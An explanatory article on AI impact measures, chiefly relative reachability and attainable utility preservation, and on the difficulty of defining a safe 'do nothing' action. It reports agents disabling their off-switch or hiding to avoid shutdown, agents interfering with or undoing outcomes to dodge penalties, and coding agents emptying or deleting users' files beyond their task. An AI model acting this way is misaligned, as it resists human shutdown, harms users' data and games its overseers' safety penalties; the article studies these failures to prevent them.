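# The null action problem: impact measures that need a well-defined "do nothing"

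## Why does an impact measure need an action that means "do nothing"?

An impact measure is a penalty that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes its environment more than its task requires. The best-known impact measures date from 2018 to 2020 and are meant for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The penalty needs a baseline for judging the agent's effects, and the leading proposals use what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. They therefore assume that the agent has a harmless action that amounts to doing nothing, called the null action or "no-op" and written ∅. The null action problem is that a real agent may have no such action, or may have one that does damage.

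### The side-effects problem

A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the problem at DeepMind, gave the standard example in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. An agent has to cross a room with a vase in the middle, and it breaks the vase by taking the direct path. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the agent could have walked around it.

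*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the reward doesn't account for vases. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and no designer will think of everything to penalize. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for one general penalty on change. They expected unplanned change to be bad on average because the world is already fairly well arranged for the people in it, so a random disturbance is more likely to spoil something than to improve it.

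Current coding agents have the same failing, but with files instead of vases. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested frontier agents on 150 innocent-looking programming tasks. One task was to append one file to another, using a script that could run several times without appending the same text twice. An agent met that requirement by emptying the source file, which the user had never asked it to modify. On average the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but they completed only 37% without causing the harm being tested for. These rates don't represent everyday use, because Chen and colleagues searched for wordings that had already led weaker agents into harm, found 1,046, and kept the 150 that scored best for quality. The harm also happens outside benchmarks. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists unauthorised deletion and corruption of files among the consequences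 that users of coding assistants reported.

### A penalty for change

The main proposals describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each time step t the world is in some state sₜ, for instance "robot by the door, vase intact". The agent takes an action aₜ and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

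Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave impact penalties a common form. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ₊₁ is the state that the agent's action produced, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline, the state the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d calculates how far sₜ₊₁ is from s′ₜ₊₁. The weight β sets how much deviation matters relative to the task.

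The penalty has a weight, β, because some tasks require irreversible change. Krakovna and colleagues contrast breaking the vase with making an omelette. An omelette requires breaking eggs, so a ban on irreversible actions would rule it out however large the reward. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds the robot saves by walking through the vase, but not the large reward for the omelette.

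An impact measure also needs a baseline. Using the past as the baseline, though it seems natural, penalizes the agent even for changes it didn't cause. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) notes that the hands of a clock move without the agent. An agent penalized for that movement has a reason to stop the clock.

The designer wants to penalise the agent's own contribution, which means comparing the actual world with a world that lacks it. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, that calling an action low-impact always requires a "default world" to compare with. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends on the current state and an action, so it can't be computed without specifying an action. Unless the designer imagines a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on, they therefore have to choose a null action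 to represent the agent contributing nothing.

Amodei and colleagues had already suggested representing "do nothing" with a passive policy, under which the robot stands still and moves no motors. They doubted this idea in the same paragraph, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive.

### Relative reachability

Relative reachability (RR) is the deviation measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed. It counts how much harder other states have become to reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

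Reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and E is the average over any randomness in the world. The maximum means the agent heads for y as efficiently as it can. γᵣ is a second discount factor that applies only to reachability. At γᵣ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. At γᵣ = 1, distance doesn't matter, and reachability is the probability of ever reaching y.

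The deviation between the actual state sₜ and the baseline state s′ₜ is then

RR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(Reach(s′ₜ; s) − Reach(sₜ; s), 0)

The formula averages over all |S| states in the world. For each state s, it takes the reachability of s from the baseline and subtracts the reachability of s from the agent's actual state. The max(…, 0) discards gains, so only lost reachability adds to the penalty.

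Averaging over all states lets the penalty keep growing with further damage after the first irreversible act. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, reaches its maximum at that first act, so an agent that has broken one vase would incur no extra penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. Suppose a world has two vases, each intact or broken, and γᵣ = 1. All four states are reachable while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase makes two of the four unreachable, for an averaged penalty of 0.5. Breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75.

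### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures impact by changes in the agent's ability to pursue goals, rather than by changes in states. Turner and colleagues worry that the designer has specified the wrong reward and will want to correct it later. Correcting it won't help if the agent has already destroyed what the right reward depends on. Nobody knows the right reward yet, but a broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore often stay able to pursue the right one.

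The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, goals that the agent does not pursue and that serve only as gauges. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. The definitions are

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

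R is the reward for the actual task, and λ plays the same role as β above. The auxiliary goals don't need to be carefully chosen. In Turner and colleagues' 2019 experiments in small gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of a few squares, five randomly drawn goals were enough.

The vertical bars make AUP penalize gains in ability as much as losses. The off-switch shows why penalizing gains is useful. Suppose that the agent will be switched off in a moment unless it hides. A switched-off agent can achieve nothing, so hiding raises every Qᵢ compared with ∅. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding, but AUP's penalty does.

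Krakovna and colleagues show that both measures add up differences in value between the actual state and the baseline. If AUP has one auxiliary goal per state, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and counts only losses, it is essentially the same as RR. In practice, RR takes more computation because it requires the reachability between every pair of states, while AUP requires only one set of Q-values per auxiliary goal.

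### What the founding papers assume about ∅

Both founding papers assume a null action without arguing for it. Krakovna and colleagues assume a special action with "the same effect as the agent being turned off" for that time step. In RR, the baseline state s′ₜ is the state a simulator of the environment returns when the agent's action is ∅. Turner and colleagues write "We assume the existence of a no-op action" and add only that the agent does nothing when it takes it. Turner's first write-up of AUP, on the website turntrout, lists a "privileged null action" in its notation. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), kept the 2019 assumption unchanged.

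"Do nothing" is easy to define in a gridworld. The 2019 agents could move up, down, left or right, or take the null action ∅ and stay where they were, which is effectively the same as being switched off.

Later work has mostly kept the assumption. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes inaction as the usual baseline in research on side effects. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which defines side effects in order to insure against them, compares each action with a null action or a no-op named in the contract.

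In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), the agent can act, wait for a human or shut down, but it cannot do nothing. Nayebi adds a "symbolic inaction" that exists only inside the penalty and by definition leaves the world exactly as it is. This assumes more than switching the agent off for a step, because time still passes while an agent is off.

### Where ∅ enters AUP

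In the penalty, ∅ is the zero point. Every action's cost is its distance from Qᵢ(s, ∅), added up over the auxiliary goals.

The scaling term is the sum of the auxiliary values after ∅, so ∅ also sets the unit in which the penalty is measured. A ratio of 1 means the agent has lost as much as it could have achieved after doing nothing. This happened in the gridworlds whenever the agent reached its goal, because the episode ended there and every auxiliary value fell to zero. The agent's reward for success was 1 − λ, so it never finished the task when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues also let the designer scale by the penalty of a mild action instead, but that penalty is also measured relative to ∅.

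AUP also uses ∅ in inaction rollouts, simulated futures in which the agent takes only the null action. It needs them because some effects are delayed. Suppose the agent will be off after two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Disabling the switch now is almost the same as taking ∅ now and disabling it at the next step, so the one-step formula gives a penalty of only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in the experiments. The 2019 planning agents therefore simulated an action followed by ∅ until step 9, and compared the result with taking ∅ at every step. In both simulations, ∅ stands for all of the agent's behaviour after the first step.

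The null action always has a penalty of zero, whatever it does in the world, because substituting ∅ for a turns each term of the penalty into Qᵢ(s, ∅) − Qᵢ(s, ∅). Turner's proofs on turntrout rely on this. One of them shows that if an agent without the penalty would rather do nothing than disable its off-switch, adding the penalty cannot reverse that preference, because ∅ has no penalty and no other action has a negative one. The same write-up also uses ∅ as an emergency stop. If the scaling term drops to zero, every other action incurs a penalty of 1.01, which is more than could be gained from any goal scored from 0 to 1, so the agent chooses ∅.

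In a constructed example with two auxiliary goals, the first goal depends on an intact vase. Action A leaves the vase intact, while action B breaks it.

| | After ∅ | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of goal 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Value of goal 2 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Penalty divided by 18 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

The divisor is 10 + 8, the sum of the values after ∅. Suppose the task reward is 1 for B, the quick route, and 0.8 for A, and λ is 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments. A's total is then 0.76 and B's is 0.70, so the agent takes the longer route and does not break the vase.

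Now suppose that only the null action changes, so that the vase also breaks when the agent does nothing. The values after ∅ are then 2 and 8, and the scaling term falls to 10. B's penalty becomes 0, and A's becomes 9, or 0.9 after scaling. The agent now gets 1 for B and 0.20 for A. Both actions have the same effects as before, but B is no longer penalized for breaking the vase, and A gets nearly the full penalty for leaving it intact.

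## Does comparing one step at a time solve the problem?

AUP compares each action with taking ∅ at the same moment. Turner and colleagues introduced this comparison, called the stepwise inaction baseline, because two simpler baselines give agents incentives to behave badly. The stepwise baseline removes both incentives, but it misses some delayed harm and needs a null action that makes sense in whatever state the agent is in.

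### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is s₀, the state of the world when the agent began. The inaction baseline at time t is the state that would hold if the agent had taken ∅ at every step since s₀. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would hold if the agent had replaced only its latest action with ∅. Suppose a robot has walked to the kitchen and now picks up a cup. The robot is still where it started in the inaction baseline, but is in the kitchen with empty hands in the stepwise baseline.

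Turner and colleagues tie each baseline to an assumption about what makes the world worth preserving. Using the starting state means assuming that the world was already well arranged when the agent arrived. Using the inaction baseline means assuming that processes already under way, such as someone cooking dinner, will arrange things well if the agent leaves them alone. The stepwise baseline allows for processes that keep adjusting to the agent, as people do.

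### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines in the 2019 revision of their paper. They used tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. For each penalty in each gridworld, they tried eight weights β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that gave the best behaviour. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired.

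The Sushi gridworld is a restaurant with a conveyor belt. A dish of sushi moves one square along the belt after every action, and a hungry person eats it at the end. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square, and it can get there equally fast with or without knocking the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it mostly left the sushi alone. With the starting-state baseline, RR and AU (the attainable-utility deviation measure that underlies AUP) both scored 0. Nobody can restore the starting state once the person eats the sushi, so the agent knocked the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. This is interference, the prevention of changes that the agent did not cause. Tuning β could not help, because the two routes are equally long and even a small penalty is enough to make the agent remove the sushi.

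The inaction baseline removes this incentive, since the person also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing. But it fails in the Vase gridworld, where the belt carries a vase that will break at the end. The agent is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt and should then leave it off. With the inaction baseline, discounted RR scored 0. The agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break. This is called offsetting, which means undoing the effects of earlier actions to lower the penalty.

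Discounted RR penalizes the rescue because the vase breaks in the baseline. States with a broken vase are close to that baseline but many steps from a state where the vase stands safely beside the belt, so the agent incurs a penalty at every step until the vase is broken. Without discounting, the number of steps doesn't matter. An agent that has rescued the vase could still break it later, so it has lost no reachability and has no penalty to offset.

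| Baseline, with discounted RR | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 (interference) | Desired behaviour |
| Inaction | Desired behaviour | 0 (offsetting) |
| Stepwise inaction | Desired behaviour | Desired behaviour |

The stepwise baseline passes both tests. The person eats the sushi whether or not the agent takes ∅ at the latest step, so the agent has no reason to interfere. When the agent moves the vase, it receives the penalty once, in the same step as the reward, and returning the vase does not cancel the penalty.

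Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with AUP. The standard version passed in all five gridworlds. With the starting-state baseline instead, the agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and with the inaction baseline it put a rescued vase back on the belt. Each gridworld is designed to expose a particular failure, so the results show that the incentives exist, but not how often they would matter elsewhere. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still adopts the stepwise baseline, because it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize inaction.

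### Without a perfect simulator

The stepwise baseline requires knowing the outcome of an action that the agent did not take. Krakovna and colleagues obtained this outcome from a perfect model of the environment, as did Turner and colleagues for their planning agents. Agents outside gridworlds rarely have such a model. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a harder test environment, concluded that RR and AUP needed further research before they could work in large, changing worlds.

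SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells. SafeLife's side-effect score measures how far the agent disturbs green cells, which don't affect the reward. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests AUP in SafeLife without a simulator. A neural network learned to estimate the value of every action, including ∅, for a single auxiliary goal. The penalty was the difference between its estimates for the chosen action and for ∅. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

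| SafeLife task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

So a learned comparison with ∅ can work in a world with billions of states, although the benefit varies a lot by task. Turner and colleagues also tried penalizing any difference from the starting state. This limited side effects well in the three tasks where the world mostly stays still, but it reduced reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually got no reward. This fits the Sushi result, where the starting-state baseline also failed in a world that changes by itself.

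The SafeLife agents faced the environments they had trained in, which makes the test easier. They also had an explicit do-nothing action, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge some environments lack.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) estimated the effects of ∅ from the agent's own experience of taking it. Where the agent had not yet tried ∅, the paper assumed the state would stay the same. In the paper's gridworlds, this gave results similar to those of an exact model.

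### Delayed effects

Comparing only the next state misses delayed harm. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Immediately after the action the vase is intact, so there is little to penalize. When it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase, because that baseline starts from a state in which the vase is already on the belt.

Turner and colleagues' off-switch case shows the size of the error most clearly. The one-step penalty for disabling the switch is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. Dividing the one-step penalty by the scaling term of 249 and multiplying by the default λ of 0.67 reduces it to less than 0.003, compared with a task reward of 1.

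The experiments confirmed this. The AUP agent that used the one-step formula disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, and at that weight it had no reason to reach the goal. The planning agent, which used inaction rollouts, did not disable the switch.

Rollouts also handle the vase on the belt. The vase breaks in the simulation that begins with the agent's action but not in the one where the agent only takes ∅, so the measure penalizes the action that caused the damage.

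Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones. The rollout value of a state s for some source of value x, such as the reachability of an intact vase, is

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · Vₓ(state after k null actions from s)

The penalty then compares rollout values instead of immediate ones. Suppose Vₓ is 1 while the agent can still save the vase and 0 once it has broken. If the agent puts the vase on the belt and it breaks after two steps, the rollout value is (1 − γ)(1 + γ), or about 0.02 at γ = 0.99. If the agent leaves the vase alone, the value is 1. The averaged penalty is therefore about 0.98, while a comparison one step ahead would give 0.

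In a rollout, the agent does nothing after its first simulated action, so the measured impact is wrong for any action that needs a follow-up, such as a jump that needs a landing.

### The open door

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can leave an agent with no reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that must open the front door of its house to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent ought to close the door behind it.

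When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase and the agent incurs a penalty. Closing the door afterwards doesn't remove this penalty. Once the agent is outside, taking ∅ leaves the door open, so the baseline now includes the broken vase. Walking on to the shop therefore adds no penalty for the vase, while closing the door takes an extra step. Under AUP, closing the door could also add a penalty, because saving the vase raises the value of any auxiliary goal that depends on the vase.

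The inaction baseline handles this case correctly. If the agent had never moved, the door would be shut and the vase whole. Letting the vase break is a lasting deviation from that baseline, which the agent avoids by closing the door.

Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes its own earlier action. Designers therefore face a trade-off. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to reverse any past action, which stops it from putting the rescued vase back on the belt but also leaves it no incentive to close the door. A baseline that runs from the start gives the agent an incentive to close the door, but also to break the rescued vase.

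Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the start. Their method rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, but only to the extent that an agent following the baseline could complete them too. If a future goal is n steps from the actual state and n′ steps from the baseline state, then in a deterministic world its value to the agent is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. Doing nothing already secures the maximum, γⁿ′, so the agent can't increase this reward by interfering. In the Sushi gridworld, a neural-network version of the method interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

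The task reward would still have to prevent the unwanted kind of offsetting. The designer could reward every state in which the vase is safe, instead of rewarding only the rescue. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm in those states. Many tasks have no distinct point of completion. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

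Lindner and colleagues would distinguish the two kinds of offsetting by their relation to the task. Opening the door is a means to the task, so the agent should be free to reverse it, but keeping the vase safe is the task's purpose, so the agent should not reverse that. They suggest using a causal model to protect the effects of reaching the goal, but this works only for tasks with a definite goal state. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved. That seems right given these two examples, because the same rule has to permit one reversal and forbid the other, and neither baseline contains the information that distinguishes them.

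### Time-inconsistency

Armstrong raises a different objection in *Subagents and impact measures*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, arguing that impact penalties make an agent time-inconsistent. An agent is time-inconsistent if its present preferences conflict with those of its future self, so that it would gain by restricting its own later choices.

AUP measures what the agent could achieve, which depends on the actions open to it. Suppose a robot's route to its goal passes near a button that matters only to an auxiliary goal. Approaching the button raises the auxiliary value and moving away lowers it, and both incur a penalty. If the robot could first bar itself from the last move needed to reach the button, it might be penalized once for that and then walk past without further penalty. It would be giving up an option it never intended to use, only because that option affects the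 penalty.

One reply is that the inconsistency depends on how the designer describes the restriction. If the state of the world records which moves are blocked, the penalty is an ordinary function of the previous and current states, and an agent that maximizes such a reward is time-consistent. Armstrong accepts the formal point but sees little practical gain in it, because the agent would still have an incentive to steer itself into a state where the moves are blocked. He also finds the same inconsistency with the older starting-state and inaction baselines, so returning to one of them would not help.

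Armstrong also found that a penalty that is zero whenever the agent takes ∅ does not cover the later actions of other systems the agent started.

### A null action for every state

Recent methods for language-model agents have to supply a baseline action at every step. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* fixes a safe default for each step in advance. The default is the available action that serves the same intent with the least outside commitment. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt AUP by replacing the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models. Their guarantee assumes that every state has a baseline action that causes no loss.

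Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with labels for ethical violations. The games have no do-nothing action, so Overman and Bayati used the option with the fewest violations in each state as the baseline. They counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the baseline's loss is zero even where every option does harm. Their results held under several plausible baselines, but they acknowledge that a baseline is difficult to specify or learn in some domains.

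With the inaction baseline, a designer only has to know what happens if the agent does nothing from the start, and a robot that never moves never picks up a heavy box. The stepwise baseline starts from the agent's current state, so the designer also has to know what happens if the robot stops moving while holding the box. This baseline fixes the offsetting problem, but only if ∅ has a sensible meaning in every state the agent reaches.

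## When is there no safe or natural way to do nothing?

Krakovna told AXRP that toy environments usually come with a clear no-op, but in the real world "doing nothing is not so well defined". This remark covers four different problems. The null action may exist but do harm. Its meaning may depend on how the designer coded the actions. The agent may affect the world just by being present. And the world may be so sensitive that every action seems to have an enormous impact compared with ∅.

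### A null action that does harm

A cleaning robot can usually stop at any moment without hurting anyone, but Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent driving on a highway stops steering, the car will probably crash. Naiff and Goel extend the point to every task that needs an unbroken sequence of actions and where stopping suddenly is harmful.

The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, because it depends on what ∅ would do in every state the agent reaches. But starting the baseline earlier doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over the wheel from a human driver. The car is already moving in the starting state, so doing nothing from the start also ends in a crash.

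In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues described a car on a winding road, where doing nothing (∅) at any point leads to a crash. An agent that spills coffee in the car incurs no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

The result also depends on whether the measure penalizes gains. A constructed example has two auxiliary goals, coffee in the cup and an intact car, and a time step long enough that the car runs off the road after a single ∅.

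| | ∅ (crash) | Careful steering | Steering that spills the coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the coffee goal | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Value of the car goal | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty on losses only | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Penalty on gains and losses | 0 | 19.8 | 10.0 |
| Penalty on gains and losses, divided by 0.2 | 0 | 99 | 50 |

A penalty only on losses, like RR's, lets the agent drive. But the penalty for spilling coffee worth 10 is only 0.1, because if the agent had done nothing, the crash would have left almost no coffee to lose.

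AUP also penalizes gains, which makes things worse here. Careful steering saves both the coffee and the car, so it differs most from the crash. Spilling the coffee brings the outcome closer to the crash, which roughly halves the penalty. If both ways of driving earn the same task reward, then for any positive λ the agent prefers to spill the coffee.

AUP magnifies the error because it divides the penalty by the sum of the values after ∅, which is only 0.2. At the default λ of 0.67, the penalty for careful driving is 66. If the task reward is 1, the agent lets the car crash. It drives only when λ is below 0.02, and then it spills the coffee.

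Shorter time steps help only a little. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the agent can recover from a single ∅, and a one-step comparison gives sensible values. But detecting delayed effects requires inaction rollouts, and the car then crashes in both simulations.

Suppose the crash becomes unavoidable after ten steps. With Krakovna and colleagues' averaged rollout value and γ = 0.99, the unspilled coffee has a value of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.10, compared with 1 in a parked car. The penalty for spilling it on the winding road is therefore about a tenth of the penalty in a parked car. A measure that compares the simulations only at a single step after the crash would give no penalty for the spill.

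Rollouts can also make a harmless action look harmful. In Lindner and colleagues' example, an agent jumps and must then act to land safely. If the rollout assumes the agent does nothing after jumping, the measure may penalize a fall that the real agent would have avoided. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next.

Researchers disagree about whether ∅ has to be safe. Lindner and colleagues say the baseline should be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on future tasks, say it only has to represent what happens by default. In their view, a bad default outcome isn't a side effect, because the agent doesn't cause it.

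That defence works for the sushi, which the person would eat with or without the agent. It works less well for a car that the agent has driven onto a winding road, because the car wouldn't be there without the agent. Running the baseline from the start, as the 2020 paper recommends, solves this if the agent starts in a parked car. It doesn't solve the takeover case, where the human would have kept driving without the agent.

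### A null action that depends on the coding

In 2018, Armstrong raised a different difficulty in an exchange with Turner about the first version of AUP. He imagined a device called the scrambler that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. Once the agent switches it on, the device changes which action each command produces.

Each action has a number, starting from 0 for ∅. The scrambler adds a pseudo-random number, computed from the history so far, to the number of each command. If the sum goes past the last action, counting starts again from 0. If there are five actions and the scrambler adds 3, an agent that sends ∅ gets action 3, which might be "move left". To stand still, it has to send action 2, because 2 + 3 = 5, which wraps round to 0.

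The agent knows the scrambling rule, so it can still do everything it could do before. Armstrong compared the change to translating the agent's commands into another language. Yet AUP gives a large penalty for switching the scrambler on, because its rollouts keep sending ∅, which the scrambler turns into a string of arbitrary actions.

Turner replied that the penalty should be high. AUP assumes a privileged null action, which the designer hardcodes into the simulated plan, so the agent doesn't search for whichever command does nothing. Switching on the scrambler stops the agent from carrying out that plan, whereas a scrambler that swapped only the other actions would incur almost no penalty.

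Armstrong accepted this. He still thought it conceptually unclean to measure a tiny change as a large one, but he could not see it causing bad behaviour, except perhaps if someone used the scrambler to blackmail the agent.

So the scrambler is probably not dangerous in itself. But under Turner's reply, the designer still has to attach the label ∅ to the right command, and it isn't always obvious which command that is. Suppose a robot arm is holding up a glass. If its commands set motor force, the natural null command is zero force, which makes the arm sag. If they set changes in position, it is zero change, which keeps the arm still. The arm can make the same movements either way, but AUP would compare them with a falling glass in the first case and a steady glass in the second.

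Text output has the same ambiguity. Naiff and Goel suggest that an empty string could count as doing nothing. Its effect depends on the software around the agent, which might wait for more text or end the session with the work half done.

A designer could try to avoid the choice by defining ∅ as being switched off. Krakovna and colleagues note in the 2020 paper that this is hard to express as a policy if the environment lacks a no-op. They leave the choice of baseline to future work.

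### An agent that is part of the world

In the scrambler and robot arm examples, the agent is assumed to affect the world only through its commands. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) question that assumption in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her and has no well-defined input or output channels. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded.

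Alexei can take the null action by not pressing any buttons. Emmy can sit still, but she continues to take up space and use energy, and other people continue to react to her.

Combining Demski and Garrabrant's account with a remark by Lindner and colleagues suggests an argument against ∅. Lindner and colleagues note that an idle agent differs slightly from one that nobody ever deployed, because an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. If some of an agent's influence doesn't pass through its outputs, then no output can remove that influence, so none is equivalent to the agent being absent.

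A delivery robot standing in a doorway, for example, blocks the way whether it takes ∅ or is switched off. If nobody had deployed it, the way would be clear. A stepwise penalty is zero while the robot stands there, because that is ∅, but it may penalize the robot for moving aside.

Armstrong came close to this argument in an earlier paper, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015), which points out that everything an AI does or doesn't do has some physical impact. Armstrong and Levinstein use a world in which the AI was never turned on as their baseline, so they have to keep the AI's existence from counting as impact. They propose sealing it in a box so that people outside can't see whether it is running. They would also exclude its electricity consumption from the measurement, although they could include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too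 small to distinguish from noise.

Even that baseline isn't simple. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that if the AI failed to come on, people would probably just try again.

The effects of doing nothing depend on the system. An idle vacuum cleaner barely affects a house, but an idle system that a hospital relies on affects patients. If the hospital had never installed the system, it might have made other arrangements.

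Being embedded also makes it harder to say what would happen under ∅. An impact measure has to evaluate ∅ even when the agent is going to do something else. If the agent can predict its own behaviour and is certain that it won't take ∅, then ∅ has probability 0. The usual calculation of an expected outcome given ∅ divides by that probability, so it becomes 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant make this point about actions in general that an agent knows it won't take.

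The five-and-ten problem shows how reasoning by logical proof can also go wrong. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so leads to more money, and otherwise takes the $10. It would therefore take the $5 if it proved the claim "taking the $5 yields $5, and taking the $10 yields nothing".

If the agent found a proof of this claim, it would take the $5, which would make the first half of the claim true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not have taken the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of the claim would make the claim true. Löb's theorem states that if one can prove that a proof of a claim would make it true, one can prove the claim. An agent that searches long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

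An impact measure built on such reasoning could likewise assign a false value to ∅. This danger is theoretical and doesn't affect AUP as Turner and colleagues implemented it. Their agents simulate ∅ or learn its value, so they never have to work out what would follow from a choice they have proved they won't make.

The theory of embedded agents is unfinished. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says that single-agent reinforcement learning typically assumes a clean separation between agent and environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, an idealized learning agent that assumes its policy can't be altered by the environment. The paper analyses a variant that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations, and reports both positive and negative results.

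*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models the environment as a universal computer that also runs the agent. In this model, an agent that outputs nothing is still a running computation, so its idleness is an event in the environment.

### A world in which every action looks large

An impact measure can fail even if ∅ is safe and clearly defined. In a chaotic environment, tiny differences grow until they change almost everything. If the distance between two possible futures doubles every minute, a difference of one millimetre grows to a kilometre in about twenty minutes.

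Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger. The movement could alter the weather and delay a conception by seconds, so a different person is born. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that gives an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which tips a close election. They don't think this should count as high impact, because many other small events could also have decided the election.

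A measure that compares the two futures in detail cannot make that allowance. Lindner and colleagues argue that such a measure will penalize every action heavily, which gives the agent an incentive to do nothing. The designer can lower the weight of the penalty until the agent acts, but the penalty may then be too low to prevent real harm.

A constructed example shows why tuning λ may not help. Suppose chaos gives a harmless action a penalty of 0.90 and a harmful one a penalty of 0.95. The harmless action earns a task reward of 0.5 and the harmful one earns 0.6, while ∅ has no penalty and no reward. The agent prefers the harmless action to the harmful one only if λ is above 2, but once λ is above about 0.63, it prefers ∅ to both. Below that, it chooses the harmful action, so no value of λ makes it choose the harmless one.

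Armstrong and Levinstein warn of the same gap. A designer might lower the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, and the next reduction might take the AI straight to dangerous behaviour. In some cases there may be no safe setting. They point out that even the news that an AI had acted could affect economic policy or future AI development.

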